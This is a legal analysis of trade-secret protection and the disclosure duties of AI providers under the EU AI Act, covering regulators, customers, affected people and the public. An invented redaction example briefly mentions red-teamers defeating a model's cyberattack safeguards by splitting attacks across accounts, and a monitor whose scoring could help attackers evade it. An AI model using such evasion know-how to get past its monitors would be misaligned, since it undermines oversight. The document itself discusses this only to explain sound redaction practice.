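Suppose a tester at the hiring company sees a manager raise the limit for acceptable errors from 0.3% to 0.5% after the results come in. The tester sends the test plan's version history to the market surveillance authority. If the company claims that its test plans are trade secrets, the claim should fail because the document reveals a breach of Article 9 and the tester acted to protect applicants. Publishing the tool's entire source code to make the same point would be much harder to defend. Recital 20 limits the exception to disclosures that reveal directly relevant wrongdoing, though it also lets courts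 protect someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that the disclosure qualified.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive also protects the tester, because Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of the Act. *European Union willingness to harmonise the concept of trade secrets*, an overview by the law firm Dreyfus, explains that the directive strengthens the position of people who report certain breaches without abolishing trade secrets. The tester needs reasonable grounds to believe that the report is true and that revealing the secret is necessary to expose the breach. Motive does not matter, so a grudge against the manager would not remove the protection. The directive generally protects going to a newspaper only if an earlier report to an authority brought no appropriate action in time, or in special cases such as an imminent danger to the public.

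### The commercial argument for secrecy

The recitals of the Directive contain the usual economic argument for trade secrets. Companies invest in new methods because being first is profitable, and they invest less if others can take those methods unlawfully and reduce the profit. The recitals include no figures to support this. Applied to safety documentation, the argument is that if rivals can copy expensive safety methods from documents, developing those methods becomes less profitable, so companies will invest less in safety or write less down.

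The first premise is true, since the simulated networks, skilled testers and new monitor in the cyberattack example all cost money. But the law requires much of this spending, whether or not a rival might copy the method. The argument therefore applies mainly to work beyond the legal minimum, including research into methods that nobody yet requires.

Rivals can only copy a method from documents they can read. They do not receive the Model Report, and the public version can leave out the details. Even a full description may not be enough for a rival that lacks the data, computing power or engineers. Rivals also learn in other ways, such as by hiring staff, studying the product or reading research papers. The risk of copying from documents is greatest for a method like Hattingh's imagined test, which took a lot of work to find but is easy to reproduce. Carelessly publishing such a method could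 do real damage.

As an invented example, suppose the monitor cost €3 million to develop and should bring in €5 million of extra profit over three years because it blocks fewer harmless requests than rival filters do. If competitors copy it after one year, the company earns only about €1.7 million of that and makes a loss. A company that expected this would not build the monitor for the extra profit, but it would still build it if it had no other way to release a model worth €50 million. The third premise therefore matters only where a safety method is itself a selling point and the company can choose whether to develop it.

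Many safety methods are not selling points. Few customers choose a language model because of how its maker tests for cyberattacks. An accident at one company can also bring stricter rules for all of them, so a company may gain when its rivals copy its safeguards. Hattingh points out that most leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. This suggests that they did not expect disclosure at that level of detail to ruin them, though it is weaker evidence about the details they left out.

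Sharing safety methods can protect more people, because once the monitor exists, other companies can use it at little extra cost. The Directive partly supports sharing, since recital 3 calls the dissemination of knowledge essential for business development. But if nobody expects to recover the €3 million, the monitor may never be built. A public grant or an industry fund could pay for such work instead, which would remove most of the case for secrecy.

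The argument ends with two predictions, that companies will invest less and that they will write less down. Lower investment is plausible for optional research, but less so for work the law requires. Writing less down is more worrying because an authority would find it hard to detect. Engineers who fear a leak can discuss the real reasons for a design in a meeting and put two bland sentences in the file. The file would then technically contain everything the Act lists, but it would be of little use to an official, or to the company's own staff two years later.

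Together, the premises support keeping the details of some safety methods from competitors and the public. But they give a company little reason to withhold those details from an authority that must keep them confidential and sells no products, unless the company expects a leak.

### The Court of Justice on who weighs a secret

The leading European judgment on claimed trade secrets and automated decisions is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK asked for this information, but the credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, argued that a trade secret meant it did not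 have to tell her more than it already had.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had told CK too little. Among other things, the company had said it gave certain data about her equal weight, which did not help her understand her score. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce that decision, CK went to court again. An expert advised the second court that the company should hand over its mathematical formula, the values it had assigned to CK, and a list of scores covering a year so that she could check its account. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required.

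The judgment of 27 February 2025 entitles a person to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. A complex formula would not satisfy this requirement, but it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. So the company's most valuable secret and the information most useful to the applicant may overlap less than both sides tend to assume.

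If the company still believes that the required information contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person receives. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out applying such a provision.

The judgment leaves open when and how a company should consult the authority. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about this and more work for authorities. The judgment interprets the GDPR, not the AI Act. For the hiring tool, it matters when an employer rejects an applicant by automated means alone and the applicant asks why. It gives journalists and competitors no right to see the technical documentation.

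### Carrying the ruling over to the AI Act

Margoni and King want to apply the same approach to Article 53 of the AI Act, which covers the documentation of general-purpose models. They point out that the Act's confidentiality duty limits what an authority may pass on but doesn't cancel the provider's duty to disclose. This matters most for the summary of training content that Article 53 requires providers to publish, since publication would destroy any secret it contained.

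Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* reports that developers object to broad disclosure because it would reveal their models' architecture, training methods and data preparation. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* replies that trade secrets cannot be a blanket excuse for withholding information, because people need some of it to exercise their rights. For example, a photographer cannot object to the use of her pictures if she cannot find out about it. Margoni and King think that the Commission's template for the summary avoids most of the conflict, because it requires providers to disclose the main datasets but not how they selected them. They also think the template errs towards secrecy, because it leaves providers too much choice about how specific to be.

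They propose that a provider should have to prove that a required disclosure would reveal a trade secret and that secrecy is necessary. The AI Office or a national authority would decide and give reasons, and its decision could be challenged in court. Even if the provider succeeded, it would still have to publish understandable information, such as the types and sources of data, the period they cover and the languages. There is a precedent in public procurement. Margoni and King explain that in *Antea Polska* (2022) the CJEU held that a contracting authority may not simply accept a bidder's claim of secrecy. The authority must ask for evidence, examine it and, as far as possible, disclose the essential content in neutral form.

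The proposal fits the direction of the case law, but someone would have to start each review. CK had a personal right to information and could take her case to an authority. The public summary is addressed to everyone, and Article 53 gives a photographer no comparable way to ask the AI Office to review a redaction. The Office would have to check trade secret claims on its own initiative and find the staff to do it.

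### Excessive claims

Hattingh explains why AI companies are likely to overclaim trade secrecy, as other companies have done for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workforce diversity figures. The definition of a trade secret is broad, so a lawyer can make an arguable case for almost any internal document, and often nobody tests the claim until it reaches a court. Until then, the company benefits from secrecy whether or not it is entitled to it. Article 7 of the Directive lets courts penalise a company for bringing an unfounded trade secret case in bad faith, but not for merely redacting too much.

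*Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, points out that outsiders can hardly judge whether a secret deserves protection until they have seen it, and by then it is no longer a secret from them. Letting an authority see the information first, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case, solves this problem only if the authority has the time and skill to examine it.

The Maltese lawyer Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, goes further and argues that the AI Act lets companies obstruct regulators simply by claiming confidentiality. He would give companies 30 days to substantiate a claim. His criticism is stronger for public documents than for those an authority requests. Article 78 governs how authorities treat trade secrets but does not entitle a provider to withhold them, and the Code of Practice does not accept trade secrecy as a reason to redact the AI Office's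 copy of a Model Report. The public, however, has to trust that most redactions are justified.

Scholars disagree about the remedy. Hattingh, writing about the American bills, would forbid companies to redact a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, and would let the state contest redactions. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, expect such exceptions to be uncertain and too broad, and to work badly. They would rather involve third parties and appoint stewards of the public interest. Hattingh concedes that nobody can list in advance what the public will need to know, and so proposes a general principle. Companies and officials would have to argue over its meaning in each case, which is the kind of uncertainty that worries Keller and Aplin. But Keller and Aplin's alternative depends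 on finding independent people whom both companies and the public trust.

A provider can make its trade secret claims easier to check, whichever side is right. *Trade Secrets In The AI Era* (Maienza, 2025), written for a law firm that advises companies, recommends keeping a file that records why each withheld item qualifies. An entry for the cyberattack company could read: "Section 6.3 gives the 14 signals our monitor combines and their weights. Nine employees have access. Finding them took 11 months. The public version says that we review requests over several days. Review this claim in June 2027." A reviewer can ask the nine employees what they signed, search for the signals in the company's research papers, and compare the entry with what the sales team tells customers. If an engineer described all 14 signals at a conference last spring, they are no longer secret and the claim fails. A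 reviewer could do none of these checks with an entry that said only "Section 6 contains confidential know-how."

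## What customers, affected people and the public are told

Customers, affected people and the public cannot demand a provider's documentation the way an authority can. Each group is entitled only to the information that specific rules give it. Some of these rules protect trade secrets, and others don't mention them.

| Reader | What the reader gets | Does the rule protect secrets? |
|---|---|---|
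| Deployer of a high-risk system | Instructions for use (Article 13) | No |
| Company building on a general-purpose model | Annex XII information (Article 53(1)(b)) | Yes |
| Company that turns a system into a high-risk one | Documentation, known failures, technical access (Article 25(2)) | Yes |
| Provider that buys a component for a high-risk system | What the written contract specifies (Article 25(4)) | Only in a recital |
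| Person affected by a decision | An explanation (Article 86) | Not expressly |
| The public | An entry in the EU database (Annex VIII) | No |
| The public | A summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Only in a recital |
| The public | Summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports (Code of Practice) | Yes |

### Instructions for deployers

A bank that uses the hiring tool must appoint trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell the provider about problems. It needs good instructions to do any of this. Article 13, in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and to contain at least:

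- the tool's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and anything known that could reduce that accuracy
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the tool could threaten health, safety or fundamental rights
- when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups, and relevant information about the data
- how to interpret the results and what human oversight the tool needs
- the hardware and maintenance it needs, and where relevant how to collect the logs
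- any changes the provider planned at the time of the conformity assessment

The hiring company could meet this standard by writing: "The tool wrongly downgraded 4 of 2,000 test applications (0.2%), and the true rate could be as high as 0.46%. We have not tested it on applications for nursing jobs." Writing "The tool is highly accurate" would not be enough. If the company knows that the rate for applicants over 55 is 2%, it should add that. The words "when appropriate" leave some choice about figures for groups, but a bank can hardly avoid discriminating against older applicants without knowing that the tool wrongly downgrades them more often.

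Article 13 has no exception for trade secrets, but a provider will seldom need one because the article doesn't require source code, model weights or the reasons for design choices. The provider can also describe its training data in general terms, for example as 300,000 applications to 12 employers in retail and finance, without naming the employers.

Providers of most Annex III systems must put the instructions in a public database, so a confidentiality agreement cannot keep them secret. If one customer needs a sensitive detail, perhaps to connect the system to its own software, the provider can send it separately under such an agreement. The instructions should still include anything that every customer needs to use the system safely.

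### Companies that build on a general-purpose model

The hiring company is itself a customer of the company that developed its language model. Annex XII lists what that provider must tell the hiring company. The list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and maximum input and output sizes, as well as the tools needed to build the model into a product. Where applicable, it also includes the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned the data.

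Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give customers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act. This can include test results and known failures, although Annex XII does not mention them. For example, a provider that knows its model judges CVs in Polish less reliably than CVs in English should tell the hiring company.

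The duty applies "without prejudice to" the need to protect trade secrets. This is better read as letting a provider give the listed information in a less revealing form than as letting it leave out any item it calls secret, because the same sentence makes Annex XII a minimum. The Code's documentation form, for example, gives customers a range for the number of parameters. A provider could likewise name the kinds of data it removed without disclosing its filter settings.

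A customer that receives too little information can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The complaint must name the provider's contact point, describe the facts and explain which provision the provider has broken. A small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

### Companies that become providers, and their suppliers

Suppose a consultancy buys a general program for sorting documents, adapts it to rank job applicants and sells it to employers. The consultancy has changed the program's purpose to a high-risk one, so under Article 25 it becomes the provider and must produce the full technical documentation. It didn't write the program, so it may be unable to explain why the developers built it as they did.

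The original developer must therefore cooperate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, specified that this means providing documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. It also made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the limit is whichever is lower.

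Article 25(5) preserves trade secret protection here. The developer could let the consultancy run its own tests and describe the program's logic to it, while keeping the source code secret. This works for an error rate, which the consultancy can measure itself, but less well for the design choices that Annex IV asks about, because only the developer knows the reasons for them. Many developers will probably avoid the duty by stating in their terms that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system.

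Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement with companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of parts and applied the same fines to breaches of this duty. Companies that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The secrecy clause in Article 25(5) refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, but not paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting error, because paragraph 3 only determines when a product manufacturer counts as the provider and doesn't require anyone to hand over information. The legislators amended the article in 2026 but left the clause unchanged. A supplier cannot rely on the clause as written to keep necessary information out of the contract. The supplier can cite recital 88, which says that suppliers should help without compromising their trade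 secrets. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to add an exception to it.

The parties can solve most of this in their contract by naming who may read the supplier's information, limiting its use to compliance and agreeing on what happens when an authority asks for it. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help small companies with little bargaining power.

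The new fines may not reach every supplier. They apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator covers deployers, importers and distributors but not a firm that only labels data or hosts software. If such a firm refuses to sign, the authority may be able to fine only the hiring company. The underlying difficulty, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, is that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act and change faster. The Commission consulted until 23 June 2026 on guidelines that cover Articles 13 and 25, according to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a page on the Portuguese government's digital portal. The final guidelines could settle what each firm in the supply chain owes the others.

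### Explanations for people affected by a decision

A bank that uses the hiring tool must tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. It must also inform its own workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

If the bank rejects an applicant on the basis of the tool's output, Article 86 entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A useful answer could be short:

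> Our software ranked your application 412th of 600. A recruiter read the first 150 and did not open yours. The software ranked it low mainly because it found no accounting qualification and less than two years of audit experience.

An applicant who has the qualification can now see that the software missed it and ask the bank to look again. The bank's answer doesn't reveal how the model weighs its inputs, and a competitor could learn more by submitting a few hundred invented applications. The bank may be embarrassed to admit that nobody read the application, but that doesn't make it a trade secret.

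The bank can give this answer only if the tool supplies the reasons. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any features that help explain the output, so the provider should build these features in before applicants start asking for reasons. The provider should also test them, because the reasons a tool gives for a ranking can be wrong. If the tool gives a missing qualification as a reason, one test is to add that qualification to the application and see whether its rank improves.

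Article 86 contains no trade secret clause, though exceptions can follow from other EU or national law. It also applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, so for fully automated decisions the GDPR right at issue in *Dun & Bradstreet* comes first. The boundary between the two rights is uncertain, because the Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a recruiter who never looks below the tool's top 150.

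Rejected job applicants probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market by then covers deployers as well as providers, so applicants rejected by an older tool may have to wait until the provider significantly changes the tool's design. They can use the GDPR right in the meantime.

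### The public database

Before selling an Annex III system, the provider must register it in an EU database that anyone can search. Under Annex VIII, the entry contains:

- the provider's name and contact details
- the system's name, its purpose and the countries where it is available
- a "basic and concise" description of the information it uses and of its operating logic
- whether it is still on the market, or the provider has recalled it
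- the declaration of conformity, the instructions for use and any certificate from a notified body

The hiring company might describe the tool's logic like this: "The tool predicts how experienced recruiters would judge an application for a given job. It uses the applicant's qualifications, work history and answers to screening questions." The database does not include the risk entries, test reports or design reasons, so a journalist can look up the tool's stated accuracy but can't check how the company measured it.

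The public learns more when a public authority deploys a system, because the authority must register its use and summarise its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. The public learns much less about systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control, where the registration entries are shorter and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read them. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure register at national level instead.

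Annex III systems that their providers classify as not high-risk also appear in the database. The provider must state which of the Act's conditions for this classification it relies on. For example, a program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. The Omnibus removed the requirement to add a short summary of the grounds and a list of the countries where the system is on sale. Its recital 22 describes this as a simplification that keeps public accountability, since an authority can still request the full assessment. But an outsider who suspects a wrong classification no longer has any published reasons to examine.

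### The summary of training content

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The exemption for open-source models does not cover this duty. The provider must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must appear on the provider's website and wherever else it distributes the model to the public, no later than the day the model goes on the EU market, according to *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May.

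In the template described in CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the provider identifies itself and the model, gives the types and sizes of the data, and lists its sources, such as public datasets, licensed private data and content copied from the web. For web content, the provider must name the top 10% of the domains it collected from, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, the provider states whether it has agreements with rights holders and what kinds of content they cover, but not who the agreements are with or what it paid.

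Recital 107 of the Act says the summary should take account of trade secrets and be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The template largely follows this, so it may not help the people with the least information. A large newspaper will probably find its domain on the list if a developer copied its archive, but a photographer with 300 pictures on a personal website almost certainly won't, because the ranking favours large sites. In places, the template encourages but does not require providers to publish more than the minimum.

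### Public versions of Frameworks and Model Reports

Article 55 does not require companies to publish how they handle systemic risk. Companies that signed the Code publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", under Measure 10.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The summary of a Model Report must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies need not publish this summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model.

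The Code lets a company remove details that would make its safeguards less effective if published, and also "sensitive commercial information". The second ground is wider than trade secrecy. The Code does not define sensitive commercial information, so a company can withhold a launch date or an embarrassing cost figure without showing that the information meets the conditions in the Trade Secrets Directive. The rule also doesn't require the company to mark what it removed or explain why.

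California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is stricter on this point. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. But they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, so the public can at least see that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. In Europe, the AI Office already holds the full version, so an official can compare it with the public version without having to request it. A company subject to both laws could reasonably follow California's redaction rules in all its public documents.

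### How to redact a paragraph

The company in the cyberattack example has to publish a summary of its Model Report. The full report, which the AI Office receives, contains this invented paragraph:

> Skilled testers had 20 business days to defeat the final safeguards. They got the model to break into 9 of 200 new networks (4.5%). The upper bound on that rate is 8%. Adding our nine-point margin gives 17%, which is below our release limit of 20%. The monitor combines 14 signals over five days and blocks a user whose score passes 0.62. The most successful testers split each attack across 11 accounts.

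A nervous lawyer might cut this to "We tested our safeguards extensively and consider the remaining risk acceptable." Nobody outside the company could check that sentence. A better public version removes only what a competitor or an attacker could use:

> Skilled testers had 20 business days to defeat the final safeguards. They got the model to break into 9 of 200 new networks (4.5%). The upper bound on this rate is 8%, or 17% with our nine-point margin, which is below our release limit of 20%. The monitor reviews each user's requests together over several days. *(We removed how the monitor scores requests because it is a trade secret and attackers could use it to avoid the monitor.)* *(We removed the most successful way around the safeguards for security reasons. We will publish it once we have fixed the weakness.)* The AI Office has the full text.

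A reader can still repeat the arithmetic, compare the result with the limit and question whether 20 days was long enough. Other developers can see from the label on the second removal that a weakness exists, so their security teams can ask about it privately. The label also commits the company to publishing the detail later.

If the company feared that the exact score would encourage attackers, it could write instead that the testers succeeded on fewer than 12 of the 200 networks. Even with 11 successes, the most this allows, the upper bound would be about 9%, or 18% with the margin, so a reader could still confirm that the model passed.

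The company should also check that the removed details don't appear in anything else it has published, such as a job advertisement. It should delete the sensitive words from the file instead of covering them with a black box, because readers can often copy the text underneath. Earlier drafts and comments stored in the file can also reveal the deleted words.

Anyone judging a redacted document can start with its conclusion and then check the evidence for it. If the document says that a risk is acceptable, it should also state the limit, the result and the kind of test. If any of these is missing, the reader should look for a stated reason. A long redaction in the evidence for a safety claim, labelled only "commercially sensitive", deserves more suspicion than a short one with a description of what was removed.

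### What companies actually publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the most detailed comparison of what companies disclose. It scores developers out of 100, and this latest edition, from December 2025, covers one main model from each of 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers prepared those for the other six, which included Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

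The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and what effects that has. The average may have fallen partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The models are now old, and the scores predate the Commission's enforcement powers. The index measures how much a company discloses, so a company that openly described poor safeguards could still score well.

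IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or the steps they take to reduce those risks, while IBM disclosed enough for outside researchers to reproduce its training data. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

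In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how they built their models. A likely reason is that business customers can refuse to buy until they get answers, an option that users of a free chatbot don't have. If so, Annex XII and Article 25 may improve disclosure more than rules on disclosure to the public, though much of the information will stay between the companies.

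The best evidence on the EU's training summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which developed a method for scoring them based on the text of the Act and the Commission's notice. AIAL's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began for new models. When enforcement started in August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported a higher count. If its preliminary list of missing summaries is right, about a third of the models that needed a summary did not have one.

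Most of the 38 summaries that the lab had evaluated by then received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public website with the assessments, has since grown to 80 summaries. The increase suggests that the threat of fines made companies publish, although a more thorough search may account for some of it. The grades reflect the lab's own view of what is useful to people who want to exercise their rights. A provider could fairly object to its usefulness grade on the grounds that it filled in every box the Commission gave it, but this objection is weak where the lab found vague or incomplete answers.

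### Objections from industry, and the replies

Google signed the Code in 2025, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements that expose trade secrets, along with slow approvals and departures from EU copyright law, could hold back the development and use of AI models in Europe. Other developers have raised the same concern about training summaries.

Walker's warning about exposing trade secrets hardly applies to the public versions of Frameworks and Model Reports, because Google may remove sensitive commercial information from them. It applies more to the training summary, where the template gives no general right to leave out a domain. A rival could use the summary's list of domains to see which sites a developer copied most from. It is unclear how useful this would be, because developers tend to copy many of the same large sites and the list doesn't show which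 pages survived filtering. The concern is strongest for documents that go to the AI Office unredacted, where the risk depends on how well the Office protects them.

Rights holders think the rules already concede too much. In July 2025, a coalition of authors', performers' and publishers' organisations called the Code and the template a missed opportunity and said they did not meaningfully protect creative work. The coalition's members find the list of domains, which Google also complained about, too short to help them enforce their rights.

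At least one developer, Anthropic, has supported mandatory disclosure. It endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill, arguing that without a legal duty, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A common duty reduces the competitive disadvantage of disclosing, because a company's rivals have to disclose the same things. A company with a new method benefits less and needs redaction to protect that method.

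IBM's score is the researchers' best evidence that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM earns its money from business customers and does not sell the most capable models, so its training methods may be worth less to a rival than Google's. The spread of scores among companies with similar secrets is stronger evidence that trade secrecy is not the main obstacle, because if it were, close competitors should be withholding much the same things. Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to incentives that all of them share.

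The AI Office is investigating whether providers comply with the rules on training summaries, according to a report by the news outlet Euractiv that AIAL cites. A first decision by the Office should clarify how much detail "sufficiently detailed" requires and whether a provider may answer a question in the template by claiming a trade secret.

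## Answering an authority that asks for documents, data or code

An authority can ask a provider for information that customers and the public will never see. Its powers range from reading the provider's documents to examining the source code, and the more intrusive powers have stricter conditions. A provider that knows these conditions can tell a proper request from an excessive one. Officials need to know them too, because a court may overturn a request that does not meet them.

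### High-risk systems: from the file to the source code

Suppose a rejected applicant complains to a market surveillance authority that the hiring tool disadvantages parents. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain in this way. The official who takes the case has the first three powers in this table, and notified bodies have the fourth.

| What the reader can obtain | Condition | Legal basis |
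|---|---|---|
| Documents that show compliance, and logs | The authority gives reasons, and the provider controls the logs | Article 21 |
| All documentation, and the training, validation and test data | Access is relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks | Article 74(12) |
| Source code | The authority gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient | Article 74(13) |
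| The trained model and its parameters (notified bodies only) | The body gives reasons, needs access to assess compliance, and has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient | Annex VII |

The official would probably begin with the risk entry on career breaks, test report T-14 and the logs for the job in question. The provider must supply them in an official EU language that the authority can easily understand. If the employer keeps the logs, the official has to ask the employer for them. Article 21 and the provider's other duties apply to the hiring tool only from December 2027.

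If the documents leave doubts, the official can examine the data. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, Article 74(12) gives the authority "full access" to the data sets used to develop the system. The official could count how many past hires had career breaks, without relying on the provider's datasheet. The Act allows remote access with security safeguards, so the 300,000 applications can stay on the company's servers. Remote access also lets the company record who opened which file.

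The official asks for source code last. They could first submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in a career break. If the tool consistently ranks the same version lower, the official has strong evidence of a problem without reading any code. The code becomes necessary if, for example, neither the documents nor the engineers can explain the difference. The official doesn't have to run every conceivable test before asking for the code, as long as the checks already done have proved insufficient.

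Officials also have the general powers in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on product checks. They can inspect business premises unannounced, buy a product under a false identity, and take it apart to see how it works. An official could therefore pose as an ordinary employer and open an account with the hiring tool.

The notified body for a biometric system has the same access to data sets as the authority. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after other means have been exhausted and have proved insufficient. The authority needs to show only one of these two conditions before it asks for source code. A provider that refuses the notified body access will not get its certificate.

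Article 74 doesn't mention model parameters. An authority that needs them would probably have to rely on its general power to demand technical data and access to embedded software.

An equality body may also want to see the hiring tool's file. Before the Omnibus, it could demand documents itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the official text of the amended Article 77, it now requests them from that authority, which must respond without undue delay and obtain missing documents from the provider if necessary. The article is also no longer limited to Annex III systems. If the documents don't show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to write to the provider directly.

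The official may also need information that the hiring company doesn't have about the language model underlying the tool. If all appropriate efforts to obtain it fail, the official can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

### General-purpose models: from questions to the model itself

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a model provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what information is wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

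Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only after finding that the information it requested was insufficient. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, without requesting documents first, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

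The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for much more than access through an API, the interface through which paying customers' software connects to the model. It can ask for source code, model weights, the servers that host the model, the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This stops the company from learning what the test covers, but also leaves it without its own record of which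 secrets the evaluators saw.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. In the cyberattack example, the AI Office could use the API to test whether the monitor still stops skilled attackers. To measure the model's full abilities, it would need a version without safeguards. It would find it harder to justify demanding a copy of the weights, unless it wanted to find out what a thief could do by retraining the model.

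Independent experts may carry out the evaluation. To judge their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must commit to confidentiality and maintain appropriate security. A company can object to an expert if it gives reasons, such as the expert's recent work for a rival, but it cannot veto the choice.

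Under Article 93, the Commission may require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings and even keep a model off the market. This requires both a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and prima facie evidence of a breach.

### Systems built on a company's own model

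The Omnibus added Articles 75a to 75c, which set out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises in place of a national authority. One such system is a hiring tool sold by the maker of the underlying model.

The Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but if it does, the information must be correct and not misleading. A decision is binding, so the company must answer fully, but it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the decision. The conditions for source code in Article 74(13) apply to both.

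| | Simple request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes |
| Fine for a false or misleading answer? | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for an incomplete answer? | The Office does not have to warn of one | Yes |
| Daily penalty for not answering? | No | Yes |

A company may still prefer to answer a simple request, because if it doesn't, the Office is more likely to issue a decision, which leaves less room to negotiate. An early answer also lets the company explain which parts are secret before the Office has settled on what it wants.

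The Office can also inspect the company remotely or on site. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If anyone obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

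Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable power to enter premises to examine a model. A company that sells both a model and a product built on it is therefore more exposed than one that sells only the model. The Office may use what it collects in an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include enforcing the rules on models. It probably can't use an inspection of the product as a pretext for searching the model team's files, since the inspection must be necessary for supervising the product.

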